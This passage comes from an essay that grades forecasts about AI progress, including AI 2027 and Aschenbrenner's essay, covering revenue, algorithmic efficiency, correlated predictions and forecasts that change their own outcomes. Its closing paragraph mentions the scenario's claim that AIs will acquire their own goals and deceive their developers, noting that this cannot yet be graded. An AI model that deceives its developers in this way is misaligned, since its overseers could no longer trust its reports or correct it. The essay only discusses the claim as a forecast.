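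This scorecard states what would change a verdict. The tracker of *AI 2027* also does this, but the *AI 2027* team's own gradings do not. The verdict on the open-model prediction would change from "wrong" back to "open" if the gap exceeded about 18 months for two generations of models in a row. One reader thought "wrong" was too harsh, since investors clearly believe that the leading companies have an advantage. The scorecard's author replied that a company can be first without being able to keep others from catching up, and that Aschenbrenner's case for locking down the laboratories depends on being able to keep them from catching up. This seems right, and it means that the one clear miss affects the essay's policy advice more than its timeline.

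Revenue was another weak point. Aschenbrenner expected about $100 billion a year by mid-2026, but the most generous figure in March was $60 billion. By July, OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached $100 billion. The forecast came true almost on time only if it refers to the leading companies combined rather than to any one of them.

Scoring the inputs of a forecast separately can show what went wrong as well as how much. A comment under the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes a retrospective by Alexander on Cotra's biological anchors and Davidson's takeoff model. Cotra and Davidson both came close on spending and the price of computing power, but they assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, when the true figure was about 200%. Over five years, 30% compounds to a factor of 3.7 and 200% to a factor of 243. Cotra had relied mainly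 on one study of an old image-recognition task, where most of the easy improvements had already happened. Aschenbrenner's estimate of a factor of 3.2 a year was nearly right. If a survey respondent had given the same date as Cotra without the inputs, nobody would know which belief to correct.

### How far early accuracy can be trusted

*AI 2027*'s own authors have graded it in the most detail. They have been fairly hard on themselves, and they publish their working. But they decide which predictions to include, which survey to use as a measure of public attention and when a vague sentence has come true. For example, the scenario predicted that companies would update their models "frequently" by late 2025, and the authors graded this as correct because releases had sped up. A reader who had taken it to mean that models would learn from new data every day or week gave the prediction a B or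 B-minus.

The graded predictions are also far from independent. Revenue, valuations, benchmark scores and computing power all rise when investors put more money into AI. By the formula used for experts who share errors, 15 predictions with an average correlation of 0.5 carry less information than two independent ones. The true correlation is unknown, but a scenario that correctly predicted the investment boom would get credit for it several times.

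Some forecasts also change the events they describe. Suppose a forecaster gives a serious AI accident a 40% chance if nobody acts and a 10% chance if regulators do. Regulators act because of the warning, and no accident happens. Scoring the 40% forecast gives a Brier score of 0.16, but the 10% forecast is the one that applied, and it scores 0.01. A scenario can also make what it warns about more likely, if executives read it and conclude that a race is unavoidable. *AI 2027* has had enough readers in government and industry for either effect to be possible, but nobody has measured them.

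The AI Futures Project's dates now assume that no government slows AI down, so the forecast won't be marked wrong if a treaty delays AI. The assumption also makes the forecast harder to refute, because if governments do slow AI down, nobody will find out whether the original date was right. The condition needs its own resolution rule, which would settle, for example, whether a company that delays a release after a failed safety test has slowed development or only completed the normal work of development.

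Early results are least useful for testing the most disputed claims. Suppose someone who expects an intelligence explosion gave a 60% chance that a leading company's annualised revenue would pass $50 billion by autumn 2026, and someone who expects AI to spread slowly gave 40%. Anthropic's revenue then favours the first view by only 1.5 to 1. In February the authors doubted that anyone could be highly confident by the end of 2026 about whether takeoff would begin in 2027.

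METR's estimate that AI is speeding up AI research is more relevant, because a sceptic about the feedback loop should have thought such a speed-up unlikely. But the scenario's forecasters hadn't expected it so soon either, so the estimate favours the original scenario over their later, slower forecasts as well as over the sceptics. It doesn't show how quickly returns to research diminish, and Erdil, debating after the estimate came out, still gave an explosion only a 10–20% chance over three years. His view will look better if AI's share of research rises through 2027 while the pace of progress stays near 1.7. Kokotajlo's will look better if each increase in automation brings a larger acceleration than the last.

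The claim that AIs will acquire goals of their own and deceive their developers has no comparable measure. According to another comment on the February grading, benchmark scores can be graded strictly, but nobody can grade "the model was aligned" until something goes badly wrong. *AI 2027* could be right about revenue, chips and coding up to the month of takeoff and still be wrong about what the AIs would do next.
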